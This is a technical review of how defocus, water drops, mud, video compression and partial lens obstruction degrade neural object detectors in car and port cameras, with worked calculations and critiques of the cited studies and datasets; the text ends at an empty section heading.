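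Drift in production cameras may be modest. In *Evaluating optical performance degradation of automotive cameras under accelerated aging*, Pandey, Kühn and colleagues (2026) put six cameras through 2,000 thermal cycles, equivalent to 80% of a camera's life by an industry formula. At intervals they projected a double cross into each camera in red, green and blue light and calculated the spatial frequency response (SFR), a measure of sharpness. Sharpness rose over the first 250 cycles, levelled off and then declined slowly. The best focus moved from near the red focal plane to near the blue one, which is closer to the lens, so the researchers infer that the sensor had moved forward. At the end, all six cameras kept more than half the contrast at 60 line pairs per millimetre.

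### Detection tests at different distances

None of these measurements involved a detector. In *Analysis of the Impact of Lens Blur on Safety-Critical Automotive Object Detection*, Molloy, Müller and colleagues (2024) ran six recent detectors at several levels of lens defocus to find the minimum SFR they need at each distance. The team created a dataset of raw images of pedestrians and cars up to 100 m away. Raw images come from the sensor before the camera's software has sharpened or compressed them, which matters because sharpening can raise the measured SFR without restoring lost detail.

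Defocus reduced detection of small objects more than large ones, and some detectors withstood blur better than others, so a minimum SFR applies to a particular detector at a particular distance. Defocus also affected detection in a much more complicated way than earlier studies had found, because of lens errors that uniform software blur leaves out.

Pandey, Kühn and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating the effect of age-induced defocus on object detection performance*, imitated ageing directly by rebuilding a modern car camera so that the sensor could move relative to the lens. They set the sensor to nine positions between +30 and −50 µm from best focus. The scene was static and contained people, bicycles and cars. To simulate an approaching car, they photographed the scene in steps from 100 m to 2 m, using all nine focus positions at every step. They labelled the objects in the sharp frames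 and compared the labels with the output of several pre-trained detectors, mostly convolutional networks.

| Distance | Result |
|---|---|
| Up to 40 m | Large and small models performed well despite defocus |
| 60 m | Acceptable at low defocus |
| Beyond 60 m | Recall below 0.5 |
| 100 m | One object detected, or none |

Precision stayed close to 1.0 in several models, so almost all of the loss was in recall. When the image was out of focus, the detectors missed objects but rarely drew a wrong box, and a car that relied on them would have received no sign that anything was missing.

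The effect of defocus at 100 m is hard to judge from this test, because the detectors found almost nothing at that distance. They may have failed there even with a sharp lens, because the objects were too small. The largest shift may also be more than ageing normally causes. The six cameras in the 2026 ageing test kept half their contrast at 60 line pairs per millimetre, so if their f-number was 2, their sensors were no more than about 23 µm from best focus. However, heat also shifts the focus, and a cheaper camera might drift further.

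### Why distant pedestrians disappear first

An object's height in the image, in pixels, is the focal length in pixels times the object's real height divided by its distance. With a focal length of 1,200 pixels, a 1.7 m pedestrian is 1,200 × 1.7 / 20 = 102 pixels tall at 20 m and about 20 pixels tall at 100 m. The blur from a displaced sensor is the same size at both distances, so a 5-pixel blur disk covers a twentieth of the nearer pedestrian's height and a quarter of the farther one's.

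Pedestrians are narrow, so the blur is worse across the width of the body. The table is based on a body half a metre wide. Its last column gives the contrast that remains after the blur disk is applied to a pattern repeating every 30 cm, such as two legs that far apart.

| Distance | Height (pixels) | Width (pixels) | Blur / height | Blur / width | Contrast left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 102 | 30 | 5% | 17% | 91% |
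| 40 m | 51 | 15 | 10% | 33% | 66% |
| 60 m | 34 | 10 | 15% | 50% | 36% |
| 100 m | 20 | 6 | 25% | 83% | 9% |

At 100 m, the little contrast that remains is also reversed, so the legs appear light and the gap between them dark. A car 1.8 m wide still covers 22 pixels at that distance, and the same blur disk spans less than a quarter of the car's width. By this calculation, as a camera drifts out of focus, the detector should miss distant pedestrians before it misses the cars beside them.

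The calculation agrees with the finding by Molloy and colleagues that small objects are affected most. The order of failure it predicts also resembles the one Pandey and colleagues observed in 2025, but their camera may have had a different focal length, so the distances aren't comparable. Shrinking the image for the detector does not change the ratios, since the pedestrian and the blur shrink together.

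If blur cuts the distance at which the camera detects people from 80 m to 40 m, a car travelling at 100 km/h has about 1.4 seconds to react and brake instead of about 2.9.

### Why the direction of the shift matters

*Defocus Aberration Theory Confirms Gaussian Model in Most Imaging Devices* (2026) compares calculated defocus with Gaussian blur for 1,225 combinations of camera settings and finds a close match, with errors typically under 1%. But the calculation leaves out all other lens errors, including field curvature, chromatic aberration and astigmatism, which Molloy and colleagues name as the source of their complications.

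A lens with field curvature forms its sharpest image on a curved surface, but the sensor is flat, so moving the sensor can blur the centre of the picture and sharpen the corners. This might make a pedestrian about to step off the kerb at the edge of the frame easier to detect and the car ahead harder to detect.

Chromatic aberration makes red, green and blue light focus at different depths. If the sensor moves towards the lens, the image may become less sharp in red and sharper in blue, leaving coloured fringes around objects. Astigmatism makes lines that point away from the image centre focus at a different depth from lines at right angles to them. One sensor position may keep the sides of a standing person sharp but smear the head and feet, and another may do the opposite.

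These errors can even make a small focus shift beneficial. *Surround-View Fisheye Optics in Computer Vision and Simulation* (2024) describes a 2021 experiment that applied a model of a simple three-element lens to two driving datasets at several focus settings. At one slightly defocused setting, most results for six networks were above the baseline. Field curvature could explain this if the shift sharpened a large part of the frame, but the slightly softer image might also have suited the networks for some other reason.

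### Whether realistic lens errors change the ranking of models

Developers usually compare how well object detectors withstand blur by testing them on round, colourless blur. In *Examining the Impact of Optical Aberrations to Image Classification and Object Detection*, Müller, Braun and Keuper (2025) checked whether the detector that does best on this test also does best with a realistic lens. They described each lens error with Zernike polynomials, a standard set of shapes that eye specialists also use to describe faults in human vision. They then used these to calculate point spread functions with realistic shapes and colour fringes.

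The resulting benchmark, OpticsBench, covers astigmatism, coma (a comet-shaped smear), trefoil (a three-pointed smear) and a mixture of defocus and spherical aberration. The researchers created five severities of each and matched their size to the round defocus blur in common software benchmarks, so any change in the ranking should come mainly from the shape and colour of the blur.

They compared rankings with Kendall's tau, which takes the number of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order, subtracts the number they put in opposite orders, and divides the result by the total number of pairs. Identical rankings give 1, and unrelated ones give about 0. For 50 image classifiers at severity 4, the average tau between round blur and the realistic blurs was 0.21, so about 60% of pairs kept their order, compared with 50% expected by chance. Some of the disagreement came from networks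 trained specifically to resist image corruption. Without them, tau rose to 0.36 for defocus with spherical aberration and 0.34 for astigmatism, but fell to 0.06 for coma.

Whether detectors rank the same under round blur and realistic lens blur depends on how strong the blur is. Müller and colleagues tested eight detectors on street scenes from the nuImages dataset. At severity 2, Kendall's tau between the two rankings was 0.79 for each of the four realistic blurs, so 25 of the 28 pairs of detectors kept their order. At severity 3, tau for coma was zero. Most scores at that severity lay within a few points of each other, so small differences could change the order. Eight detectors are also too few for a firm conclusion. Still, a developer choosing between two detectors with similar scores under strong round blur shouldn't expect their order to hold for a real lens.

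The errors followed the same pattern as in the test with the movable sensor. Müller and colleagues estimated the loss in average precision due to each kind of mistake on COCO photographs with OpticsBench blur. The loss due to missed objects rose from 6.0 to 14.4 points and the loss due to wrong classes from 2.7 to 5.3, while the loss due to boxes drawn on empty background fell from 4.0 to 2.2.

They also simulated 100 real lenses, chosen from 718 published photographic lens designs to cover the whole range of quality. Eight detectors averaged 47.0 mAP on 1,000 clean COCO images and 38.6 through the lenses. The average was 40.9 with blur from the centre of a lens and 35.7 with blur from the edge. The overall loss of about 8 points is much smaller than the 21 points the same detectors lost on OpticsBench, whose severities are meant to test the limits of recognition.

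Lens sharpness predicted these losses well, with a correlation of at least 0.84 between a lens's MTF50, averaged over the frame, and the detectors' average mAP. Measuring sharpness is therefore a good way to judge which of two lenses will give better detection on average. Testing with round blur, however, is a poor way to judge which of two similar detectors will cope better with a given lens. The simulation used design data for perfectly built lenses and added no sensor noise. In a separate example with a lens like those in cars, moving one element sideways by just 10 µm added coma and astigmatism.

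### What a maker could specify

SFR is already among the measures in IEEE 2020, a standard for image quality in driver assistance, as Image Engineering's *Automotive Image Quality* lists them. To turn it into a requirement for detection, a maker has to start from the distance at which the car must detect a pedestrian. Suppose tests of the chosen detector show that it works as long as the blur disk is no wider than a tenth of the pedestrian's height. That fraction is only an illustration, and a maker would have to measure it. For the camera in the earlier examples, the limits would be:

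| Required distance | Widest blur (pixels) | Lowest SFR50 (cycles per pixel) | Largest focus shift (µm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 10.2 | 0.07 | 43 |
| 40 m | 5.1 | 0.14 | 21 |
| 60 m | 3.4 | 0.21 | 14 |
| 100 m | 2.0 | 0.35 | 9 |

Doubling the distance doubles the SFR50 that the camera needs and halves the focus shift it can tolerate. These figures are for an otherwise perfect lens. A real lens is already somewhat soft at best focus, so it tolerates less drift.

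In the 2026 ageing test, contrast stayed above 0.5 at 60 line pairs per millimetre, which is 0.126 cycles per pixel with 2.1 µm pixels. According to the table, a camera that only just kept half its contrast at that frequency would meet the example's requirement out to about 36 m. That is reassuring for a parking camera, but it may not be enough for one that has to detect pedestrians from a fast car.

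A single SFR value from the centre of a new camera at room temperature would miss most of the problems in this section. A useful SFR limit would apply at several points across the frame, in two directions and for each colour, over the full temperature range and after ageing. If the camera sits behind a windscreen, the test should include the windscreen. *Windscreen Optical Quality for AI Algorithms* (2023) argues that the car industry's two current measurements, refractive power and MTF, cannot establish the sharpness of a windscreen on its own.

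SFR also doesn't measure noise or scene contrast. It compares fine detail with coarse detail in the same image, so fog that halves the contrast of both leaves the value unchanged. In *Information Capacity as a Predictor of Perception Performance*, Geever, Brophy and colleagues (2026) propose using information capacity, which combines sharpness with signal-to-noise ratio and is measured in bits per pixel. They placed synthetic people and cars on a simulated test chart, varied its blur and contrast, and ran several detectors on it. Every detector's accuracy stayed roughly constant above 0.25 bits per pixel. For YOLOv10m, knowing the information capacity removed 1.66 bits of uncertainty about accuracy, compared with 0.49 bits for MTF50.

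Part of that advantage comes from the test's design, since MTF50 hardly responds to the changes in contrast. One of the researchers also works for Imatest, a company that sells software for measuring image quality. But contrast does vary on real roads, and a camera that passes an SFR limit at noon can fail to show a pedestrian in a dark coat at dusk. A maker could therefore use an SFR limit to check each camera's focus and also require a minimum information capacity at the lowest light in which the car is supposed to drive itself. The value of 0.25 bits per pixel comes from a synthetic chart, so the maker would first need to check it against photographs from the actual camera.

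## Mud and water on the lens

A splash of mud suddenly blocks parts of the camera's view and leaves others clear, whereas a lens drifting out of focus gradually blurs most of the frame. Mud can also be removed, so a car that detects it can correct the problem.

### Water drops on a cover glass

A water drop lets almost all light through, but it degrades the image because it acts as a tiny lens and bends light away from where the camera would have focused it. In *Effect of Droplet Contamination on Camera Lens Surfaces* (2025), Kim, Yang and colleagues measured how much real drops reduce a camera's sharpness and detection performance. They fixed a flat cover glass in front of the lens and compared bare glass with glass that had a hydrophobic coating. Water spreads out on bare glass, which is hydrophilic, and forms beads on the coating.

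The researchers first placed single drops of 1 to 10 microlitres (µL) in the middle of the glass. The edge of a drop met the bare glass at 66° and the coated glass at 112.5°. If each drop is a slice of a sphere, a 3 µL drop is about 2.7 mm wide on bare glass and 1.9 mm on coated glass, so it covers twice the area on bare glass. The drop on bare glass has a focal length of about 4.5 mm, and light passing through it reaches the sensor badly out of focus.

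MTF50, the sharpness measure from the previous section, fell by roughly 10% with the smallest water drops and 80% with the largest. The loss was at most 20% with coated glass but averaged more than 60% with bare glass.

For the detection tests, Kim and colleagues showed pictures on a large monitor and photographed it from a metre away through clean and wet glass. Two halogen lamps beside the camera imitated headlights and street lights. One set of pictures showed people 5 to 50 m from the camera. Through clean glass, the YOLOv8x detector scored an mAP of 0.989 on the people who appeared largest and 0.74 on those who appeared smallest, who covered about 565 pixels each. On bare glass, drops larger than 3 µL hid the people completely and mAP fell to zero. Smaller drops harmed detection more for people who appeared small than for those who appeared large. In one heavily contaminated condition,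 the score for the smallest group fell from 0.74 to 0.12.

The researchers then sprayed the glass to imitate rain and measured how much of it the drops covered.

| Water sprayed | Coated glass covered | Bare glass covered |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 mL | 13% | 22% |
| 0.5 mL | 37% | 46% |
| 1.0 mL | 44% | 55% |

Kim and colleagues tested four detectors of different designs, YOLOv8x, RTMDet, DetectoRS and the transformer-based DINO, on 600 pictures from cars and surveillance cameras. All four lost the most accuracy under the heaviest spray and did worse behind bare glass than behind coated glass. The researchers reported mAP losses of up to 90% with bare glass and below 60% with coated glass.

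A sharpness test may understate this kind of harm. On coated glass, a single drop reduced MTF50 by at most a fifth, yet detection losses were much larger. The two figures may come from different amounts of water, but there is also a physical reason to expect a gap. MTF50 describes an edge in one region of the image, and a drop can ruin a small patch containing a pedestrian while the rest of the region stays sharp.

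Using a monitor made the test repeatable but left out much of a real drive. The lamps never moved, the drops didn't run across the glass in the wind, and every object was on a flat screen at the same distance.

### Simulated mud and the size of the detector

Mud blocks light as well as scattering it. In *Performance Degradation of Object Detection Neural Networks Under Natural Visual Contamination*, Csikor and Hollósi (2026) used a driving simulator to render 7,288 clean images of six scenes, including a car park, a roundabout and a snowy main road. They then rendered each image ten more times with increasing amounts of mud. The mud ranged from half-transparent smears to patches that hid everything behind them.

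To measure the mud, they compared each dirty image with its clean counterpart and calculated the share of pixels whose grey value had changed by more than a set amount. This share runs from 0.35% to 16.2% in their example images. Thin smears and thick lumps count equally once they pass the threshold, and mud as bright as the road behind it isn't counted. A figure of 12% therefore doesn't mean that mud completely hid 12% of the view.

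Csikor and Hollósi tested several sizes of YOLOv8, YOLO-World, YOLO-NAS, YOLOv11, YOLOv12 and RT-DETR, all trained on COCO photographs and none adjusted to the simulator. They summed up each detector's resistance to mud in one number:

RI = 1 − (average relative loss)

The robustness index (RI) is the average share of its clean score that a detector keeps across recall, two versions of mAP and the F1-score, which combines precision and recall at one confidence threshold. A detector that loses 10% of its clean score on two of these measures and 20% on the other two has an RI of 0.85.

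The smallest versions of YOLOv8, YOLOv11 and YOLOv12 had the lowest indices, although they did well on clean images. Medium-sized versions scored nearly as high as the largest ones. Among the families, YOLOv11 had the highest index at nearly every level of mud. RT-DETR was also robust, but even its smaller versions are large networks. A developer who picks the smallest detector because it does well on clean images may therefore see its performance drop more than expected on a muddy road.

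The losses grew with the amount of mud, but not smoothly. Several detector families did markedly worse at about 12% coverage than at neighbouring levels. To explain the dip, the researchers calculated a second measure that gives dirty pixels more weight the closer they are to the image centre, and it peaked at the same level. They conclude that mud near the centre does more harm. This is plausible for a forward camera, because the road ahead and the small, distant objects on it appear there. However, the simulator placed the mud at random, and the evidence is largely that one dip coincides with one peak. Moving the same patch of mud around the frame would be a stronger test.

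### Dirt and video compression together

In many cars, video has to travel from the camera to a separate computer that runs the detector. An uncompressed colour stream of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels at 30 frames per second takes about 1.5 gigabits per second. Compressing it 70 to 1 reduces that to 21 megabits per second, which matters in a car with ten or more sensors.

In *Automotive DNN-Based Object Detection in the Presence of Lens Obstruction*, Baris, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how well neural networks detect vehicles in compressed video when something partly blocks the lens. They generated artificial obstruction patterns modelled on real ones and compressed the video with the common H.264 standard. On unobstructed video, performance stayed stable up to a compression ratio of 70 to 1. With obstruction, accuracy fell by between 7% and 90%, depending on the conditions. Retraining on obstructed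 and compressed images improved performance by up to 35%, but losses still reached 90% when the obstruction affected more than 80% of the pixels.

H.264 compression may add to the harm done by a dirty lens because of how it saves space. The encoder describes each small block of the image as a sum of patterns and rounds the strength of each pattern. Suppose it rounds to the nearest multiple of 40. A faint pattern with a strength of 30 is kept as 40. If dirt lets only 60% of the light through, the same pattern has a strength of 18, and the encoder rounds it to zero. A compression setting that a carmaker approved on clean video could therefore remove objects that a dirty lens had only made fainter.

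### The gap between the lens and the dirt

Mud may sit directly on the lens of a bumper camera, but several centimetres in front of the lens when the camera is behind a windscreen. To measure how this distance matters, Park, Choi and colleagues built *CLP* ("contaminated lens protectors"), a dataset for the CVPR 2026 computer vision conference. They mounted a smartphone in a 3D-printed holder with slots for a glass plate 0, 1, 3 and 5 cm from the lens. They photographed 300 scenes without a plate, through a clean plate and through a plate with mud, water drops or condensation.

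*CLP* evaluates semantic segmentation, not object detection. A segmentation network assigns every pixel a class, such as "wall" or "table", instead of drawing boxes. The score, mIoU, is the IoU of the predicted and true regions of each class, averaged over all classes. A drop in this score cannot be converted into a number of missed pedestrians, but the score does show how much recognisable information gets through the glass.

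The table gives the mIoU, in percent, of SoMA, a network designed to cope with unfamiliar conditions. Park and colleagues trained it only on photographs taken without a plate.

| Plate | 0 cm | 1 cm | 3 cm | 5 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 57.4 | 57.6 | 57.2 | 57.5 |
| Water drops | 55.2 | 51.9 | 51.8 | 51.5 |
| Condensation | 32.7 | 36.9 | 37.2 | 35.5 |
| Mud | 36.1 | 33.5 | 25.2 | 22.5 |

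For all eight networks compared, mud did more harm the farther it was from the lens. The path of the light may explain this. Light from a distant point arrives as a parallel beam as wide as the lens opening, say 4 mm. When the muddy plate is right against the lens, beams from every part of the scene pass through nearly the same 4 mm circle. Mud in that circle blocks a similar share of each beam, so the whole picture becomes dimmer and hazier. When the plate is 5 cm away, beams from directions 10° apart cross it almost 9 mm apart. A 6 mm lump can then block one beam completely and miss the other, so part of the scene disappears.

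Condensation spreads evenly over the glass, and its effect changed little with distance. SoMA lost only a few points to water, far less than Kim and colleagues found. The scenes may explain some of this difference, because *CLP* contains many walls, floors and tables, which are much larger than a distant pedestrian. Each scene had only one kind of dirt, so the rows of the table include different scenes, and comparisons within a row are more reliable than comparisons between rows.

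### How a car finds dirt on its own lens

A car's software has to recognise dirt on the lens from the dirty image alone because, unlike a simulator, it has no clean copy for comparison. Much of the published work comes from Valeo, a car parts supplier. In *SoilingNet* (2019), Uřičář, Křížek and colleagues defined the task, collected 76,448 images from the four cameras around a car, and trained a neural network on 45,868 of them.

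Annotators outlined each patch of dirt and labelled it opaque if it was impossible to tell what lay behind it, or transparent if it blurred or distorted the scene but let the colours show. The label depends on how the patch affects the view, not on what it is made of, so a thick splash of water can count as opaque. The software then divided each image into tiles of 64 by 64 pixels, and the network predicted which kinds of dirt each tile contained. To save computing power, this network shared its first layers with the one that already detected objects in the same images.

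The network found about 99% of the dirty tiles on every camera, but 29% to 41% of the tiles it flagged were not dirty. One cause was motion blur at high speed, which looks much like transparent dirt.

A related system, *SoildNet* (2019), labelled each tile with the class that covered the largest share of it. In *TiledSoilingNet*, Das, Křížek and colleagues (2020) pointed out that a tile can then be labelled clean even when the scores for dirt add up to more than half, as when a network scores it as 47% clean, 35% opaque, 13% semi-transparent and 5% transparent. Their network instead estimates the share of each tile that each class covers. The typical error was about 10 percentage points, and this part of the network ran roughly ten times as fast as one that labels every pixel.

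Das and colleagues also published tile-by-tile results for a version that chooses one class. It flagged 99% of the dirty tiles and 9% of the clean ones. Since the test images held about two clean tiles for every dirty one, 85% of the tiles it flagged were dirty. But on most days a lens is almost clean. If only one tile in a hundred were dirty, the same error rates would lead it to flag about nine clean tiles for every dirty one. Clouds and sun glare caused many of the mistakes, because both can resemble opaque dirt.

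A system can reduce false alarms by waiting until most of the tiles look dirty, or until the same tile has looked dirty for some time, since dirt usually stays put while the scene moves behind it. *Raindrops on Windshield* (2021), a dataset of 8,190 video frames, used this to save work by outlining the drops by hand in only one frame out of every 50 to 100 and copying the outlines to the frames in between.

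Another way to keep false alarms down is to look only for obvious faults. Ma, Yan and Wu (2026), in *Clean-Reference Streaming Detection of Lens Occlusion and Photometric Transitions*, describe a rule-based monitor for surveillance cameras. It reacts when something over the lens removes the image's texture or when the brightness changes abruptly. In one test it found 67% of the faults it was designed for and under 2% of the others. It raised no false alarms in about nine hours of video, although a sample that short can't rule out a rate of one every three hours. Such a monitor could catch a hand over the lens but would probably miss a thin splash of mud that leaves most of the texture visible.

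### Cleaning, switching off or lowering confidence

Uřičář and colleagues list several ways a car can respond when it detects dirt on the lens. One is to wash the lens, which their own system does with warm water that also melts ice. Each false alarm wastes water from a tank that someone has to refill, so a washing system needs dirt detection with high precision.

The car can also stop using the camera. Ganesh Sistu, who worked on Valeo's public dataset WoodScape, told the conference magazine CVPR Daily that a car with dirt on its lens should turn off automated driving and return control to the driver. This works only if a driver is ready to take over, and it is drastic when the mud covers one corner of one camera.

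A milder response is to keep the detector running and lower the confidence of its output in the dirty tiles. Uřičář and colleagues thought this required care because severity is hard to judge and because a neural network combines information from across the image, so dirt in one place might affect detection in another. They noted in 2019 that nobody had studied this.

Another limitation is that lowering confidence changes only the boxes the detector has drawn. When mud hides a cyclist, there may be no box to change. For the warning to be useful, the path-planning software has to treat a dirty tile as road hidden from the camera rather than as empty road.

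The classes matter because the best response depends on the kind of dirt. If the mud is opaque, the system should wash the lens or ignore that part of the view. If the smear is transparent, the detector may still work, and software might be able to clean up the image. However, the networks often confuse the classes. In the results of Das and colleagues, only 58% of transparent tiles were labeled correctly, while 24% were labeled semi-transparent and 17% opaque.

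### The leak in WoodScape

WoodScape includes 5,000 public images with dirt labels, 4,000 for training and 1,000 for testing. In *Soiling detection for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, Beránek, Diviš and Gruber (2025) found that this split is faulty because frames from the same sequence appear in both sets. Each sequence usually contains seven or eight frames of the same scene from the same camera.

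Researchers call this data leakage. A network that has trained on one frame of a sequence can recognise the same splash in another frame without having learned what mud looks like in general. The problem may affect almost the whole test set. If each sequence has eight frames and a random split puts one frame in five in the test set, the chance that a test frame has no other frame from its sequence in the training set is about one in 80,000.

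Scores on the original division are therefore probably too high, and they are weak evidence of how a network handles dirt it has never seen. Beránek and colleagues made a new division of 4,503 training and 497 test images that keeps all images from a sequence in the same set, but they did not run the same networks on both divisions to measure the difference in scores.

Valeo's published scores come from its larger private collections, so the finding doesn't directly apply to them, but they could have the same weakness. Das and colleagues took every fifteenth frame of video recorded at 30 frames per second, so consecutive images are half a second apart. They describe how they balanced the classes between the training and test sets but do not mention keeping all the images from a recording in the same set.

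Beránek and colleagues also checked the labels by hand. They found clear errors in 685 images, such as outlines that stop partway across the picture, and vague distinctions between classes in 519. In about 1,375 images, the labels were inconsistent, with the same scene marked as transparent in one frame and semi-transparent in the next. If no image was counted twice, these problems affect about half of the public dataset.

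Unclear definitions cause much of the difficulty in labelling dirt on the lens. *Ensemble-based Semi-supervised Learning to Improve Noisy Soiling Annotations in Autonomous Driving* (2021) explains that WoodScape separates transparent from semi-transparent dirt by whether a person can recognise an object through it, and people disagree about what they can recognise. Beránek and colleagues propose a more concrete test. Dirt is transparent if lines seen through it keep their shape, as with a little dust, and semi-transparent if lines bend or colours become unrecognisable but objects remain visible.

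Training on subsets with the worst labels removed hardly changed accuracy, except with the strictest and smallest subset. This suggests that a few thousand careful labels train a network about as well as a larger number of careless ones. But the test set kept its original labels, so a network would have lost points for a correct prediction wherever the label was wrong. Bad labels may also partly explain the confusion between transparent and semi-transparent tiles in earlier work.

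The new study also compared nine networks that label every pixel. The best labelled 94% of pixels correctly. *TiledSoilingNet* scored 87.4%, and Beránek and colleagues conclude that pixel labelling is superior. The comparison is weaker than it looks because, as they acknowledge, the two figures come from different sets of images. They also describe the older system's tiles as 4 by 4 pixels, but Das and colleagues divided each image into a 4 by 4 grid, so the older score counts tiles that each cover a sixteenth of the image.

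### Blowing the rain away

Physically cleaning the lens avoids the need to guess what lies behind the dirt. *A Cost-Effective and Climate-Resilient Air Pressure System for Rain Effect Reduction* (Sabry, Gorospe and Olaverri-Monreal, 2026) describes a blower that keeps rain off the cameras of a research car at Johannes Kepler University Linz. The blower runs on the car's 220-volt supply and pushes air through half-inch tubes to a flat nozzle beside the lens. The resulting curtain of air breaks up drops and drives them off. The parts cost less than 100 euros.

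The researchers filmed a pedestrian for 100 seconds in each of three conditions and ran YOLOv4-tiny, a small detector from 2020, on the video.

| Condition | Frames in which the detector found the pedestrian |
|---|---|
| Dry | 100% |
| Rain, no air | 8.3% |
| Rain, with air | 41.6% |

The air multiplied the detection rate by five, but the detector still missed the pedestrian in more than half of the frames. A car that follows another vehicle or tracks a pedestrian needs detections in several frames in a row. If the frames were independent, the chance of three detections in a row would be 7% with the air and less than 0.1% without it. In practice, detections and misses come in runs, because a drop that blocks the camera's view in one frame usually blocks it in the next.

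Rain in the air also blurs and hides objects, which a lens cleaner can't fix, and the test doesn't separate this effect from that of drops on the glass. The researchers also couldn't film with the lens cleaner on and off at the same moment, so the rain may have been heavier in one recording. The test used one pedestrian, one camera and a few minutes of December rain, which is enough to show that the idea works but not to predict how well it would work in another storm or at motorway speed.

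The tube can branch, so the system should be able to serve several cameras, but the researchers measured only one. The blower is rated at an air speed of 338 km/h and a flow of 12 cubic metres per minute. At that speed, a half-inch tube carries only about 0.7 cubic metres per minute, so the tube limits the flow well before the blower does. Splitting the tube's flow between four cameras would leave less air for each, unless every camera had its own tube from the blower.

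The alternatives also have drawbacks. According to Sabry and colleagues, an ultrasonic cleaner, which shakes drops off by vibrating the lens cover, costs more than 100 euros per camera and needs its own electronics. Water-repellent sprays wear off. The rain deflectors that film crews use can cost several thousand euros each.

A hydrophobic coating needs no power, and it helped with every drop size that Kim and colleagues tested. Drops slid off their coated glass once they exceeded 5 µL, compared with 10 µL on bare glass. A coating and an air curtain might work well together, since beads of water give the air more to push against than a flat film does, though neither team tried the combination. Dried mud, however, sticks to the glass, and a car will probably still need water to remove it.

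## Partly blocked views: ship detection and hidden objects

A port may have dozens of surveillance cameras, some of them hard to reach. If frost, oily grime or a windblown object covers part of a lens, the port may have to keep using that camera until someone can clean it. Meanwhile, staff need to know how far to trust the ship detector that runs on the images. In *Integrity Assessment of Maritime Object Detection Impacted by Partial Camera Obstruction*, Costa de Oliveira, Carrillo-Perez and colleagues (2023) measured how quickly such a detector fails as more of each ship is hidden.

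They take the word "integrity" from satellite navigation. A position fix is never exact, so a navigation system can also report a protection level, a bound within which the true position lies with high confidence. Applied to a camera, an integrity assessment looks for particular faults and gives a statistical measure of how far to trust the output. (In image forensics the same word means that nobody has altered the picture.)

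The researchers treat lens obstruction, such as dirt, as a fault that may need repair, and occlusion, such as one ship passing in front of another, as a normal event. Obstruction can also be deliberate. *The Translucent Patch* (2021) showed that an attacker can make a detector miss a chosen kind of object by placing a patch on the camera's lens.

### Covering part of every ship

The images came from ShipSG, a public collection of 3,505 daylight photographs of a lock in the port of Bremerhaven. They show 11,625 ships in seven classes, including cargo ships, tankers and tugs. The team trained Faster R-CNN on 80% of the photographs, and it reached an mAP of 0.826 on the rest. For the obstruction test, they used 200 photographs containing 672 ships, all from the remaining 20%.

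They then drew a patch over every ship in each photograph. The patches covered 20% to 90% of the ship's box, in steps of ten percentage points. Each patch started at the left, right, top, bottom or centre of the box and came in five shades, from nearly black to light grey. The paper gives a total of 176 versions of each photograph, including the clean one. That total fits seven patch sizes, but the paper lists eight.

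IoU is a poor way to score this test. If a patch hides 60% of a ship from one side, a perfect box around the visible part has an IoU of 0.4 with the ship's full box, which would normally count as a miss. Costa de Oliveira and colleagues instead counted a ship as found if the detector gave the right class and the centre of its box lay within the ship's boundaries.

The share of ships found fell almost in a straight line as the patches grew. The team summed up the results with the F1-score:

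F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of correct detections, FP the number of wrong boxes (including those with the wrong class) and FN the number of missed ships. Averaged over all classes, F1 fell from about 0.9 to 0.1. An F1 of 0.9 means about two mistakes for every nine ships found, and an F1 of 0.1 means 18 for every ship found.

Wrong boxes were most common when the patch covered 50% to 60% of the ship. At higher coverage, the detector often drew no box. Cargo ships were an exception. Their F1 score stayed at about 0.5 from 40% to 90% coverage, and the researchers had no explanation for this.

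They averaged F1 over the position and shade of the patch, so the results don't show whether hiding the bow hurts detection more than hiding the middle of the hull. The patches also moved with the ships, whereas real dirt stays in one part of the frame and may hide one ship completely while leaving the next one clear. This may make little difference to the average. If the number of ships found falls linearly as more of each ship is hidden, hiding 30% of every ship should reduce recall about as much as hiding 30% of the ships completely.

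### Reading a score from a blocked camera

On clear photographs, correct boxes nearly always had confidence scores close to 1, so a low score usually meant a mistake. Covering part of a ship with patches lowered the scores of correct boxes and made them more varied. With 60% of a ship covered, correct boxes scored about as high as misclassified ones did on clear photographs. An operator who still treated low scores as mistakes would dismiss many correct detections.

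To correct for this, the team fitted a beta distribution, a flexible curve for values between 0 and 1, to the scores for each ship class, patch size and outcome. They then compared each new score with these curves using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which for a single score measures how far into a curve's tail it lies. Among law-enforcement ships, the scores for correct detections with 40% of the ship covered overlapped with those for misclassifications on clear photographs, so the same score could come from either.

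Costa de Oliveira and colleagues also suggest using the F1 curve to choose between cameras that disagree. If the curve were exactly straight, the expected F1 would be about 0.72 for a camera with 20% of each ship hidden and about 0.37 for one with 60% hidden, so the system would give more weight to the first camera.

Both ideas require an estimate of how much is hidden. The team propose outlining the obstruction with a segmentation network, which could measure how much of the frame is blocked. But the curves depend on how much of the ship is blocked, and the system can't estimate that for a ship it hasn't detected.

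### Detecting the obstruction itself

*Partial Camera Obstruction Detection Using Single Value Image Metrics and Data Augmentation* (Costa de Oliveira, Niemi and colleagues, 2022) compared several statistics that reduce an image to one number, testing them as warnings of partial obstruction. Even skewness, which needs only the image's histogram, detected it well. The same group's 2023 experiment did not test any image measure as a warning.

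Skewness measures how lopsided the grey values are. It is the average cubed distance from the mean, divided by the cube of the standard deviation. If half of an image's pixels have a grey value of 100 and half have 160, the histogram is symmetrical and its skewness is 0. A patch with a value of 30 over a fifth of the frame changes the skewness to −0.47, and a patch with a value of 230 changes it to +0.47. A patch with a value of 130 leaves it at 0, so a mid-grey smear could go undetected. A large dark ship could have the same effect as a dark patch until it leaves the frame.

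The group's 2024 paper, *Multi Sensor Cross Layer Integrity Framework* (Costa de Oliveira, Sill Torres and Garcia-Ortiz), proposes a wider system that checks for faults in the raw sensor data, in the detector's output and again after combining several sensors. A fault at one level would change how much confidence the system places in the next. The group planned to simulate an autonomous ship with a camera, a laser scanner and satellite positioning, but the paper has no results. Neither this paper nor the 2023 study tests how blur or brightness affects ship detection, or whether filtering out bad images helps.

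### Blur and blocked views in a larger ship benchmark

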